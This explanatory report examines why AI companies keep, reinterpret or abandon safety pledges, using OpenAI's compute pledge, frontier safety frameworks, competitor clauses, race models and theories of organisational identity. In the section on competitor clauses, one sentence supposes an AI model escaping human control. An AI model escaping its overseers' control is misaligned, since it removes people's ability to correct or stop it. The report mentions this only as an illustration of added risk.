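# Why AI developers adopt, keep or abandon safety commitments: organisational identity and culture

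## AI safety commitments and what happens to them

An AI safety commitment is a public statement by an AI developer that it will, or will not, do something to limit harm from its AI. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has published many such statements since its founding in 2015, and so have rivals such as Google and Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. They range from single sentences to long policy documents with version numbers. Most are voluntary, and a company that breaks one rarely faces a legal penalty.

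AI companies have kept some commitments to their own disadvantage, rewritten others and dropped a few. In July 2026 a panel of outside reviewers graded nine developers for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks from AI. The reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or eliminated earlier promises to pause development at stated danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Several reviewers share the institute's worries, so the grades partly reflect their outlook. Still, the companies changed promises they had written themselves, and why they did so is mostly a question about how organisations behave.

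Commitments usually come mixed with other kinds of statement. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which announced a new team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, is an example. OpenAI wrote that such systems could arrive within the decade, which is a prediction and can turn out false without anyone having broken their word. Its goal was to solve the core technical problem in four years, and it admitted that it might fail. It planned to build an automated researcher, check it, and then test the whole process by deliberately training badly behaved models, though it expected the plan to change. It also wrote that it was dedicating 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to the problem. This was a commitment, because OpenAI had the power to carry it out and outsiders could fairly complain if it didn't.

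Sometimes a developer itself says which of its statements are binding. In October 2024, Anthropic described the safeguards it was building for future models on its safety policy page. It labelled these descriptions non-binding, unlike the requirements in the policy itself.

### Five kinds of commitment

The broadest kind of commitment is the founding mission. OpenAI started as a nonprofit research laboratory and says its purpose is to ensure that AI benefits all of humanity. It added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, and the nonprofit's yearly expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). An agreement with regulators in October 2025 left the nonprofit's board in charge of the business but made it easier for investors to profit. Elon Musk, an early backer, sued the company, claiming it had betrayed its mission.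 It is hard to say whether it did, since almost any product might benefit humanity.

Frontier safety frameworks, which are companies' published policies for testing their most capable models for severe risks and safeguarding them, are far more specific. They are built from if-then commitments. If a model reaches a stated capability, the company must have stated safeguards in place or pause the work until it does. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, has a "High" threshold for biology, which a model crosses if it gives people with only basic training meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI commits not to release such a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the higher "Critical" threshold, where a model could help an expert devise a dangerous new threat, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development. *Common Elements of Frontier AI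 Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that helped to originate the idea, counted twelve companies with such policies. Nine set conditions for halting a release and eight for halting development.

Companies also make joint pledges to governments. In July 2023, seven companies agreed to eight commitments with the White House, including testing models before release and marking AI-generated images. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed the following July. Sixteen companies went further at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit* reproduces their pledge not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds set in advance. The signatories listed in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) include Amazon, Google, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu.

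Limits on use apply more to customers than to the models themselves. Google pledged in 2018 not to build AI for weapons and dropped the pledge in 2025. Anthropic has refused to let the US military use its models for AI-controlled weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (Duffy and Eadicicco, 2026) reports, citing a source familiar with the talks, that the company kept both limits in February 2026 when the defense secretary threatened a $200 million contract.

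The fifth kind is a promise of money, staff or computing power ("compute"). OpenAI's 20% pledge is the best-known case, and its history shows that a promise can go wrong in many ways even when it specifies a number.

### What became of the 20%

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, two of its senior scientists, and pledged it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Both resigned in May 2024, and the company disbanded the team of about 25. Days later, in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) reported that half a dozen people who knew the team's work had all told him it never received close to that amount. The team's compute came from a budget that managers reset each quarter, and they routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets.

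Most of Kahn's sources thought the shortage grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members tried and failed to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman. Sutskever had been the only person on the team with the standing to argue for its share. But another source thought the team had been short from the start. Tech Brew, summarising a New Yorker investigation, later put the team's share at 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

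Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends on how the promise is read. OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had "secured to date", which is a fixed amount. If a company had 100,000 chips in July 2023, it would have promised the equivalent of 20,000, which would be only 2% of its total once it had a million. The 20% was also to be spread over four years, and nobody told the team how. One of Kahn's sources said this could mean 20% in each year, 5% in each year, or almost nothing for three years and most of it in the fourth. On the last reading, OpenAI has until July 2027 to keep its promise.

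OpenAI's pledge also raised the question of who would receive the compute. In the summer of 2024, five US senators asked whether OpenAI would honour the pledge, the first question in their letter (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, *Letter to OpenAI*, 2024). The company replied that it would, and described a promise of 20% of its compute for safety-related research over several years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). Altman wrote in a public post that the compute was for safety efforts across the whole company (reprinted in NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers*).

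He had a point about the team, because the original announcement expected many teams to contribute, but his claim about the purpose was weaker. In 2023 the compute was for aligning superintelligence, which means making systems far smarter than people follow human intent. The announcement treated the safety of current products such as ChatGPT as separate, existing work, whereas the phrase "safety efforts" covers both. The Superalignment team clearly did not get what the announcement led people to expect, but the wording is loose enough that OpenAI can continue to claim it has kept its word.

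### Five outcomes, and why observers dispute them

A company keeps a commitment if it does what it promised, on the terms it gave. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage by any clearly more capable model, and in February 2026 it published one for Claude Opus 4.6. In revision by open procedure, the company changes the terms in public, by a process it has announced. Anthropic did this in October 2024 when it lengthened the interval between certain tests from three months to six, and it disclosed at the same time that its latest round had run three days late. In reinterpretation, the company keeps the wording but changes what it means, as OpenAI did with its "20%" promise. In a quiet breach, the company fails to do what it promised and does not tell anyone. In withdrawal, it drops the promise, as Google did with its promise on weapons.

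One event can fall under two of these categories. In February 2026, Anthropic published a new numbered version of its policy that removed its pledge to pause training, and publicly gave its reasons. The change was both an open revision of the policy and a withdrawal of the pledge.

Vague wording makes it hard to tell whether companies have kept their safety commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored sixteen signatories, but the text they had signed gave no criteria for compliance. One clause, for example, has companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". The July 2023 version also covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company whose models stayed below that level could sign it and have to do very little. To score the companies, the researchers had to break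 the eight commitments into thirty yes-or-no indicators of their own. OpenAI scored 83%, Apple 13% and the average company 53%.

Even these scores measure disclosure as much as conduct. Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had published, and eleven of the sixteen got zero for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Some of the eleven may have protected their weights well but kept quiet about it for security reasons. Others hardly develop models. When a company publishes nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether it has kept its pledge, which is why much of the evidence about broken pledges comes from former employees.

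Observers can also disagree because a company has made two promises about the same thing. On 12 September 2026 Altman pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic in giving independent evaluators the same access as employees. On 29 September OpenAI and five other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary pact. Its controls include outside evaluators, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described it as deliberately light-touch. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that in November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors and presented the agreements as support for its commitments under the accord.

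The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the agreements plausibly satisfy the accord but clearly fall short of Altman's pledge. The projects are short, the assessors cannot read the company's internal messages, and none of them is tasked with checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. He adds that the pilot could lead to fuller access.

### Identity and culture

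Two ideas from the study of organisations recur in explanations of this record. Organisational identity is what members take to be central, distinctive and lasting about their organisation. Organisational culture is the set of shared assumptions and habits that shape how people work and which concerns they take seriously.

Suppose a restaurant's staff are proud that it is the place in town that serves only fresh fish. That is the restaurant's identity, and they would be upset if the owner bought a freezer. On a busy Friday, a junior cook thinks a tray of cod smells slightly off. In one such kitchen, the cook throws it out and nobody remarks on it. In another, the cook remembers what happened to the last person who held up an order, and serves the cod. Both kitchens may be equally proud of their fish, but their cultures differ, and customers can't see that from the menu.

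People who argue about AI companies appeal to both identity and culture. Anthropic has made a claim about its identity by describing itself as the AI company with a "soul". When Leike left OpenAI, he complained about its culture, saying that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November 2026, also blamed an internal culture that puts growth ahead of safety. Both men had a quarrel with the company. Their criticisms were about its habits and priorities, which a company can let slide while its stated mission stays the same.

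### Timeline, 2015 to December 2026

- 2015: OpenAI begins as a nonprofit research laboratory.
- 2018: Google pledges not to build AI for weapons.
- 2019: OpenAI creates a for-profit subsidiary.
- 2021: Former OpenAI employees found Anthropic.
- July 2023: OpenAI pledges 20% of its compute to aligning superintelligence.
- July 2023: Seven companies make voluntary commitments to the White House.
- September 2023: Anthropic publishes the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy.
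- November 2023: OpenAI's board dismisses Altman, who returns within days.
- May 2024: OpenAI disbands the Superalignment team.
- May 2024: Sixteen companies sign the Seoul commitments.
- February 2025: Google drops its weapons pledge.
- September 2025: California enacts SB 53, which obliges large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it.
- October 2025: OpenAI completes its restructuring.
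- February 2026: Anthropic removes the pause pledge from its policy.
- August 2026: OpenAI pauses part of its training for two weeks, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reported.
- September 2026: Six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.
- November 2026: OpenAI signs agreements with four outside assessors.

### Four explanations

The first explanation, based on incentives, is that companies keep pledges that benefit them and drop them when the drawbacks outweigh the benefits. The second, based on identity, is that companies keep pledges their members regard as part of who they are, even when doing so hurts the business. The third, based on outside legitimacy, is that companies adopt the pledges that governments, peers and the public expect of a responsible developer, whether or not the daily work changes. The fourth, based on everyday culture,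 is that pledges gradually weaken, without anyone deciding to abandon them, through small exceptions that seem reasonable to the people making them.

OpenAI's compute pledge fits all four explanations, so it does little to settle which is right. The chips could earn more in products. The team's champion lost his standing in a dispute over the company's purpose. OpenAI made the promise in a month when developers were keen to look responsible in Washington, and it fell short gradually, one quarterly budget at a time.

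The explanations differ, however, on whether a company will drop a pledge that becomes expensive or its members will fight to keep it. They also differ on whether practice never matched the published policy or matched it at first and later fell short, and on what might make a pledge last: pressure from employees, a legal structure that protects the mission, or only outside enforcement.

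## The view that companies keep the pledges that pay

According to the incentive explanation, a company treats a safety pledge like any other business decision, so when keeping the pledge becomes expensive, it weighs that expense against the harm that breaking the pledge would do to its business. Even managers who care a great deal about safety can find that paying for precautions their rivals skip means losing customers, talent and funding to those rivals. Employees and investors who hold equity add to the pressure, because a delay can lower the value of their shares.

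Most companies have selfish reasons to make safe products. Customers avoid dangerous ones, courts award damages and regulators impose fines. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, argued that these pressures are weaker in AI. Buyers can't easily judge how risky a model is, the harm often falls on people who never bought it, and a large enough disaster would cost more than the company could pay. There was also little AI regulation at the time. Drug companies also profit from getting to market quickly, but law and liability make them pay for their failures, which is probably why they don't compete by skimping on safety.

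### The safety race as a game

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) present a small mathematical model in which n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. Here e is the level of enmity between teams, which ranges from 0, where they don't mind who wins, to 1, where they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

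Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety level s by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning in a rival's place is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/µ. But it also loses ε/n from the added risk of disaster in cases where it would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at s = µ/(en), or at complete safety if that number is above 1.

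With two teams, and with µ and enmity (e) both equal to 1, each team picks a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If enmity drops to 0.5 with two teams, both take full precautions and there is no risk of disaster. The risk also falls as µ rises, because skimping on safety then does less to help a team win.

This race is more dangerous when teams know about capabilities. In the two-team case with maximum enmity, the chance of disaster rises from one half to two thirds if each team learns its own capability, and stays at two thirds if everyone's capabilities are public. A team has a reason to take risks with safety if it knows it is weak, or if it is leading and sees a rival close behind. AI companies publish test scores for most of their models, so they have a fair idea of how close their race is.

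Both teams would do better if they could trust each other. Each has an expected payoff of 0.25 at one-half safety and would have 0.5 at full safety. But if they agreed on full safety, either could improve its odds by secretly cutting its precautions, and the other would have to follow. This is a collective action problem, because each team has a reason to abandon the outcome they both prefer.

Askell and colleagues worked out when a company should cooperate by developing AI responsibly. Call its payoff a if both it and its rival develop responsibly, b if only it does, c if only its rival does, and d if neither does. If it thinks the rival will cooperate with probability p, it should cooperate when pa + (1 − p)b is greater than pc + (1 − p)d. Cooperation therefore becomes more likely if the company trusts its rival more (higher p), if it gains more from shared caution (higher a), if it loses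 less by being the only careful company (higher b), if it gains less by cheating alone (lower c), or if it expects a worse result when everyone cheats (lower d). OpenAI's 2018 charter is relevant to how much a company loses by falling behind, because in it OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building general AI first.

Real companies also deal with each other repeatedly, so they can reward caution and punish cheating, which makes cooperation easier than in a single round. The race may also have no fixed end. Late entrants often do better than pioneers, as Askell and colleagues point out, and if being first is worth little, there is less reason to hurry. Askell and colleagues treat companies as pure profit-seekers only to analyse a worst case. They don't believe the assumption, and they warn that it can be self-fulfilling,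 since a company that expects its rivals to cheat will put a low value on p and cheat too.

The obvious remedy, a contract between the companies to pause together, may be illegal. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists restrictions on output among the antitrust problems that cooperation between AI companies could raise in the United States. He adds that fear of an investigation may deter companies even when it has no good legal basis. So companies mostly make separate promises and watch what the others do.

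### What makes a promise credible

Outsiders have good reason to believe a promise if they can see that the company will be better off keeping it. Some companies arrange this by making their promises hard to break. A logging firm can sell an environmental group the right to decide how it cuts trees, and a manufacturer can build pollution controls into its plant. A published safety policy is easier to abandon, because the board that approved it can usually approve a new one. When Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in February 2026, Semafor reported that a board member contrasted the new, more flexible policy with tying the company "to the mast", an allusion to Ulysses, who couldn't untie himself.

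An example with invented numbers shows how a company could make a pledge and later break it without changing its goals. The company is considering a pledge to pause if its model crosses a danger threshold. Making the pledge would gain it 1.5 in trust now from customers, recruits and officials. The model has a 0.2 probability of reaching the threshold. If it does, the company would lose 10 by pausing if its rival continues, but only 2 if the rival also pauses. It would lose 4 by breaking the pledge.

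If the rival is going to continue, the company will break its pledge, since 10 is more than 4. It should still make the pledge today, because 1.5 minus 0.2 times 4 leaves an expected gain of 0.7. Outsiders who knew these numbers would see the breach coming and offer less trust, but they rarely know them. If the rival is going to pause, the company will keep its pledge, since 2 is less than 4, and the expected gain is 1.1. If the company isn't sure what the rival will do, it will pause only if it is more than 75% confident that the rival will too.

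A heavier penalty would deter the company from making the pledge at all. If breaking the pledge carried a penalty of 12, the company would pause even on its own, and everyone could rely on its word. But the pledge would then be worth 1.5 minus 0.2 times 10, or −0.5, to the company. With these payoffs, a company facing a determined rival will offer a pause pledge only if the penalty is low enough that it would rather break the pledge than pause alone. To get a pledge that binds, someone has to raise the reward above 2, change what the rival does, or make the pledge compulsory.

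With the original penalty of 4, the pledge stops being worth making once the chance of reaching the threshold passes 37.5%. A company that made its pledge years earlier has a growing reason to rewrite it as its models approach the threshold, provided that rewriting it would lose the company less trust than breaking it.

### Pledges that forestall laws

A pledge may benefit a company partly by heading off a stricter law. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modelled this for pollution as a game in three stages. Companies first decide how much to clean up voluntarily. Consumers then decide whether to organise and lobby for a stricter law, which takes time and money. Finally, the companies make and sell their products under whatever rules apply. The companies' best move is often to clean up just enough that lobbying no longer seems worthwhile. They needn't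 clean up at all if organising is very hard for consumers. If it is very easy, they may be unable to afford enough cleanup to prevent lobbying.

Maxwell and colleagues tested the idea on seventeen toxic chemicals that the US government didn't regulate, total emissions of which fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992. The researchers used the share of a state's residents who belonged to conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation, and corrected for the possibility that pollution itself drives people to join. States with more members had lower emissions. Membership might also reflect how much local managers and customers care about pollution, so the result doesn't clearly prove that companies were afraid of new laws. In the model, voluntary action can leave both sides better off than a lobbying fight would, because they avoid its cost.

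Voluntary programmes seem to weaken demand for laws. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports experiments in which fairly modest environmental programmes made voters, activists and government officials less keen on strict regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined. The White House pledges of July 2023 had a similar form, since several leading developers signed the same undemanding text together. Companies trying to prevent a law would be likely to sign such a text, but so would companies that wanted to be seen cooperating or thought the pledges were sensible.

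Companies that do more than necessary can end up worse off. Lyon and Maxwell (2016), in *Self-Regulation and Regulatory Discretion*, showed in another model that if a law passes anyway, regulators may demand more from companies that have shown they can do more. AI companies have faced a similar risk since California passed SB 53, because a generous promise in a published framework can now become a legal duty. OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May on how its practices align with legal requirements in California and the EU, and left the practices that go beyond the law in its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic also covers legal compliance in documents other than its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The companies could be separating the documents simply to keep them organised, but the separation also limits how far regulators can hold them to their voluntary promises.

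### Competitor clauses

A competitor clause is a provision that lets a company lower its safeguards if a rival proceeds without equivalent ones. Anthropic's original 2023 policy allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor being on the verge of causing a global catastrophe, and only after consulting the government. Anthropic adopted a much broader clause in October 2024. Google DeepMind followed in February 2025 and OpenAI in April. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that, by October 2025, six of the thirteen organisations with safety frameworks compared their own risks with those of competitors' models in some way.

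The wording differs a good deal between companies:

| Developer and version | When rivals matter | What the company may or must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | It has a clear lead in highly capable models, or all competitors with such models have strong safeguards | It must delay if necessary, until it can make a strong safety case (when leading) or match its competitors' safeguards |
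| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another developer builds or releases a model with "High" or "Critical" capability without comparable safeguards | It may lower its own safeguards, on four conditions |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Public models with similar capabilities have weaker security | It may adjust its recommended security levels |
| Meta, February 2025 | A catastrophic scenario could happen without Meta's model | The model doesn't count as a "critical" risk |

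OpenAI has the most explicit exception. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets the company change its requirements in response to a rival only if it rigorously confirms that the rival has acted, publicly admits the change, judges that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and stays more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause within a day of its publication.

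Google DeepMind's clause is vaguer. In February 2025 the company wrote that its use of the safeguards might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September but still says some safeguards have limited value to society unless the whole field applies them. Meta needs no separate exception because it includes a comparison with other models in its definition of the risk. If a rival has already released an equally dangerous model, it is hard to argue that a disaster "would not occur without this particular model". However, Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how Meta applies this test.

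Anthropic used to promise safeguards by default and allow itself an exception. Since February 2026 it has instead listed the situations in which it promises to delay. These promises cover only "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace its whole research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic has not promised to delay if a careless rival is close behind, although it writes that it would "strongly consider" a pause in such cases.

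All this is close to what one would expect on the incentive view. Anthropic promises to delay when it has no close rival or when its rivals are also being careful, which is when it loses least by delaying. It matches the company in the illustrative example that keeps its promise when the cost is 2 and makes no promise when the cost is 10. An exception like OpenAI's reduces the penalty for not pausing, since a company that uses it hasn't technically broken a promise. Suppose the penalty falls from 4 to 1. With a 0.2 chance of reaching the threshold, the clause saves the company 0.6 on average, so the company should include it unless it reduces initial trust by more than 0.6. It probably won't reduce trust that much, because few customers read that far into a safety policy.

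But a company that cared only about safety might write the same clause, so the motive can't be inferred from the wording alone. If a rival has released a dangerous model with no safeguards, one company's restraint may protect hardly anyone. Anthropic defended its 2026 rewrite with this kind of collective-action argument.

The safety argument for these clauses also has gaps. A company has to know that its rival's model is as capable as its own and has weaker safeguards, and it can seldom be sure of either. Even if it is right, Williams and colleagues argue, lowering its own safeguards can increase the total risk. Criminals may not have heard of the rival's model, or may do more damage with two models than with one. Harm to users' mental health grows with the number of users. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, a second such model roughly doubles the chance of an escape.

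These clauses can also cause the race they are meant to respond to. If each company may lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful developer, that developer sets the standard for everyone. OpenAI's condition that it must stay more protective slows this decline but doesn't stop it, because a company can meet the condition by being only slightly better than a very bad rival.

### Predictions and the problem of reputation

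If the incentive view is right, companies should adopt pledges when the thresholds that trigger them look remote, when politicians are threatening to legislate, and when their rivals are signing too. They should keep the pledges that demand little of them and those whose breach outsiders would notice. As the thresholds come closer and rivals catch up, or as the threat of new laws fades, they should weaken their pledges, and prefer rewriting them to openly breaking them. A company's founding ideals should make little difference, so two companies with similar rivals and customers should behave alike.

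OpenAI's compute pledge fits this view well enough, since outsiders couldn't see the team's budget. The spread of competitor clauses fits too. A company that slows down alone, as Anthropic did in November 2026, is harder to explain. Anthropic postponed training its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It also paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, said that no security incident had prompted the delay.

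A defender of the incentive view can reply that the delay improved Anthropic's reputation, which is partly right. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei writes that many recruits joined because of the company's responsible practices. He says he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then nearly always take more interest in the practice. But Amodei also writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Defenders of the incentive view can count every such sacrifice as an investment in trust. They can say that a company kept an expensive pledge because its reputation was worth the money, or broke it because its reputation was worth less. The view's main weakness is that it explains very little, because its defenders can fit it to any outcome by deciding afterwards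 what the reputation was worth.

The best reply is to measure the incentives before looking at the outcome. Maxwell and colleagues did this by using conservation-group membership to gauge the threat of regulation, instead of inferring the threat from the clean-up. For AI companies, researchers could record how many months separate the leading models, which bills are close to passing, and how much revenue comes from customers who ask about safety, and only then predict which pledges will survive. They could also look for promises that a company keeps at real expense when nobody outside can tell, since keeping those can't improve its reputation.

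Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. On those figures, the delay uses up only part of a typical lead. It would set the company back much less than an open-ended pause, so a self-interested company might accept it in return for better security. The incentive view therefore predicts that Anthropic will resume training in January if its rivals haven't slowed down. If Anthropic instead extends the delay while they overtake it, with no sign that customers or regulators are rewarding it, the incentive view will be wrong about this case.

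## The view that companies keep the pledges that say who they are

According to the identity explanation, a company keeps some pledges because its members feel that it would no longer be the same company if it broke them. A vegetarian at a barbecue turns down a sausage because she doesn't eat meat, without working out whether one would do her any harm. If enough people at an AI company think about a pledge this way, the company may keep it even though its managers can see an advantage in breaking it.

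The explanation draws on constructivism, the view in international relations that norms and identities shape what actors want, as well as what they can get. It also draws on research into how members of an organisation come to share an idea of what it is, and what they do when events threaten that idea.

### Two ways of deciding

*The Institutional Dynamics of International Political Orders* (March and Olsen, 1998) describes two ways people decide what to do. Under the logic of consequences, they compare the likely results of each option and choose the one that best serves what they already want. Under the logic of appropriateness, they ask what kind of situation they are in and what someone in their role should do.

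Most decisions involve both identity and calculation, and there are several accounts of how the two combine. One is that companies follow whichever logic is clearer. A company that knows exactly what it promised, but can't tell what it would lose by delaying, will tend to keep its promise. If it knows what it would lose and the promise is vague, it will tend to decide by calculation, so companies are likely to abandon loosely worded pledges first. Another account is that one logic decides the main question and the other decides the details. A company might build powerful models because it sees itself as that kind of company, and then set its release dates by calculation.

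March and Olsen also suggest that people often enter an arrangement for what they can get out of it, then acquire rules and an identity through experience and pass these on to newcomers. A company could adopt a safety pledge to please its customers and, some years later, employ hundreds of people who would resign if it dropped the pledge. In that case, incentives could explain why the company made the pledge, and identity could explain why it kept it.

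Finally, supporters of either logic can treat the other as a special case. An economist may see rules as shortcuts that save people from bargaining each time. A constructivist can say that some roles, such as an investor's, require calculation. March and Olsen still think the two logics are different enough to count as separate explanations.

### How a norm takes hold

A norm is a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, Finnemore and Sikkink (1998) argue that norms develop in three stages. In the first, emergence, committed individuals persuade others to accept the norm. For example, Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker who was at the battle of Solferino in 1859, helped to found what became the Red Cross and campaigned for armies to treat medics and the wounded as neutral. In the second, the cascade, many states copy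 the early adopters because they feel pressure to conform, want to look legitimate, or have leaders who want to think well of themselves. In the third, internalisation, people take the norm for granted and stop arguing about it.

Votes for women followed this pattern. Only twenty states adopted women's suffrage between 1848 and 1930, all under strong pressure from campaigners at home. In the next twenty years about forty-eight more adopted it, including countries with no such pressure. Many norms never reach the tipping point that starts such a cascade. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that it rarely comes before about a third of states have adopted the norm, but they admit that nobody has a good theory of why it comes when it does.

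Frontier safety frameworks spread from one company to twelve in about two years, and they look like a norm in the early part of a cascade. Anthropic had hoped for something like this, which it calls a "race to the top", where one company's stricter practices lead rivals to copy them. This is a good example of what Finnemore and Sikkink call strategic social construction, in which people calculate how to change what others regard as proper. Anthropic could sincerely hold a norm and still be strategic about spreading it.

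The frameworks are far from internalised, though. When a norm is internalised, hardly anyone feels a need to explain it, as with women's right to vote today. AI companies were still rewriting their frameworks in 2025 and 2026 and arguing in public about when a developer should pause.

Norms can be bad as well as good. Finnemore and Sikkink point out that slavery depended on many people thinking it appropriate. Employees who see their company as the one that always ships first could feel as strongly about a launch date as others do about a safety test.

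### The nuclear taboo

*The Nuclear Taboo* (Tannenwald, 1999) examines the best-known case of a norm that ruled out an option. The United States has not used nuclear weapons since 1945, even in wars against enemies that had none. Fear of retaliation can't explain this, so Tannenwald compared American decisions in four wars to look for another explanation.

In 1945 there was no taboo against using nuclear weapons, and most of the leaders who knew about the bomb assumed they would use it on Japan. During the Korean War, President Truman and his advisers discussed atomic weapons on and off. Military chiefs worried that they had few bombs and few good targets, diplomats warned that much of the world would be horrified, and some officials thought using the weapons would be wrong. During the Vietnam War, President Nixon considered a massive attack on North Vietnam that might have included nuclear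 weapons, but cancelled it after huge protests. Tannenwald doubts that Nixon had moral objections of his own, but Nixon feared the objections of others.

By the Gulf War of 1991, the United States hardly considered using nuclear weapons. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest conventional army, and its troops were massed in a desert, where small nuclear weapons would have killed few civilians. Military planners looked at some nuclear options, but political leaders never deliberated on them. A Pentagon official told Tannenwald that nuclear weapons "were not part of our mindset". The White House chief of staff, John Sununu, reportedly said, "we just don't do things like that".

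Tannenwald set out in advance what evidence would support each explanation. If leaders cared only about material consequences, the records should show them discussing escalation, targets and stockpiles. If there was a taboo, some leaders should call nuclear use wrong in itself or not discuss it at all. She also distinguished leaders who shared the taboo from those who, like Nixon, saw it as just another drawback to weigh because other people held it.

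The United States may have held back in 1991 because it could win without nuclear weapons. Tannenwald agrees that it could, but replies that the stigma on nuclear weapons was one reason it had developed such good alternatives. This is plausible, but it makes the taboo harder to refute, because having no need for nuclear weapons then counts as a sign of the taboo's success. Silence about nuclear weapons is also weak evidence of a taboo, because people seldom discuss options they don't need. Sununu's remark is better evidence because it includes a reason, but people can talk about a taboo that has little influence on them. In *Does the Nuclear Taboo Constrain India and Pakistan?*, a later essay, Tannenwald (2021) found plenty of such talk in South Asia and a fragile taboo.

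In Tannenwald's account, leaders during the Korean War, five years after Hiroshima, mostly treated breaking the norm against using nuclear weapons as one drawback to weigh against others. It took decades for them to follow the norm without thinking about it. The oldest frontier safety framework is three years old, so someone who fully accepts this account should still expect leaders to openly discuss breaking most AI safety pledges. Google dropped its pledge against building AI for weapons after seven years, so even that much time doesn't guarantee that a pledge will become a taboo.

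The coalition dropped about 250,000 tons of conventional bombs on Iraq in 43 days and wrecked water and electricity systems that civilians depended on. Tannenwald also argues that the stigma on nuclear weapons drew attention away from this destruction and made it easier to accept. An AI company with one famous red line might similarly escape scrutiny for conduct that stops just short of it.

### What members think their organisation is

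Most AI companies have had far less time than states to develop an identity. The idea that an organisation has an identity comes from a 1985 book chapter by Stuart Albert and David Whetten. They described it as a set of claims about the organisation's central character, its difference from others and its continuity with its past, according to Talking About Organizations' *Stuart Albert*.

Hatch and Schultz (2002), in *The dynamics of organizational identity*, explain how such claims interact with culture. Members can state their organisation's identity, but its culture consists largely of assumptions they never put into words. They express some of these assumptions when they describe the organisation to outsiders. Outsiders form an impression and react to it. Their reactions influence how members see the organisation, which gradually affects what members take for granted at work.

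In a much-cited 1991 study of this process, Jane Dutton and Janet Dukerich interviewed managers and employees at the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey and traced how it dealt with homeless people on its premises between 1982 and 1989. The Port Authority ran airports, bridges, tunnels, a large bus terminal in Manhattan and, at the time, the World Trade Center.

Employees mostly described the Port Authority as expert, ethical, good at fixing things and definitely not a social services agency. So when more homeless people started to gather in its bus terminal in 1982, managers treated them as a police matter and had officers remove them under an anti-loitering law. By 1985 there were homeless people in the airports and the World Trade Center as well. In 1987 the city repealed the loitering law, and the police union, which was in a contract dispute, gave the press unflattering stories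 about the Port Authority. Members of the public complained that it was evicting people inhumanely.

The Port Authority formed a special team and by 1988 was paying for two drop-in centres for homeless people. City officials were reluctant to run the centres, so Port Authority staff became resigned to dealing with the problem themselves and began to feel heroic about it. By 1989 they saw their organisation as a "quiet advocate" for the homeless.

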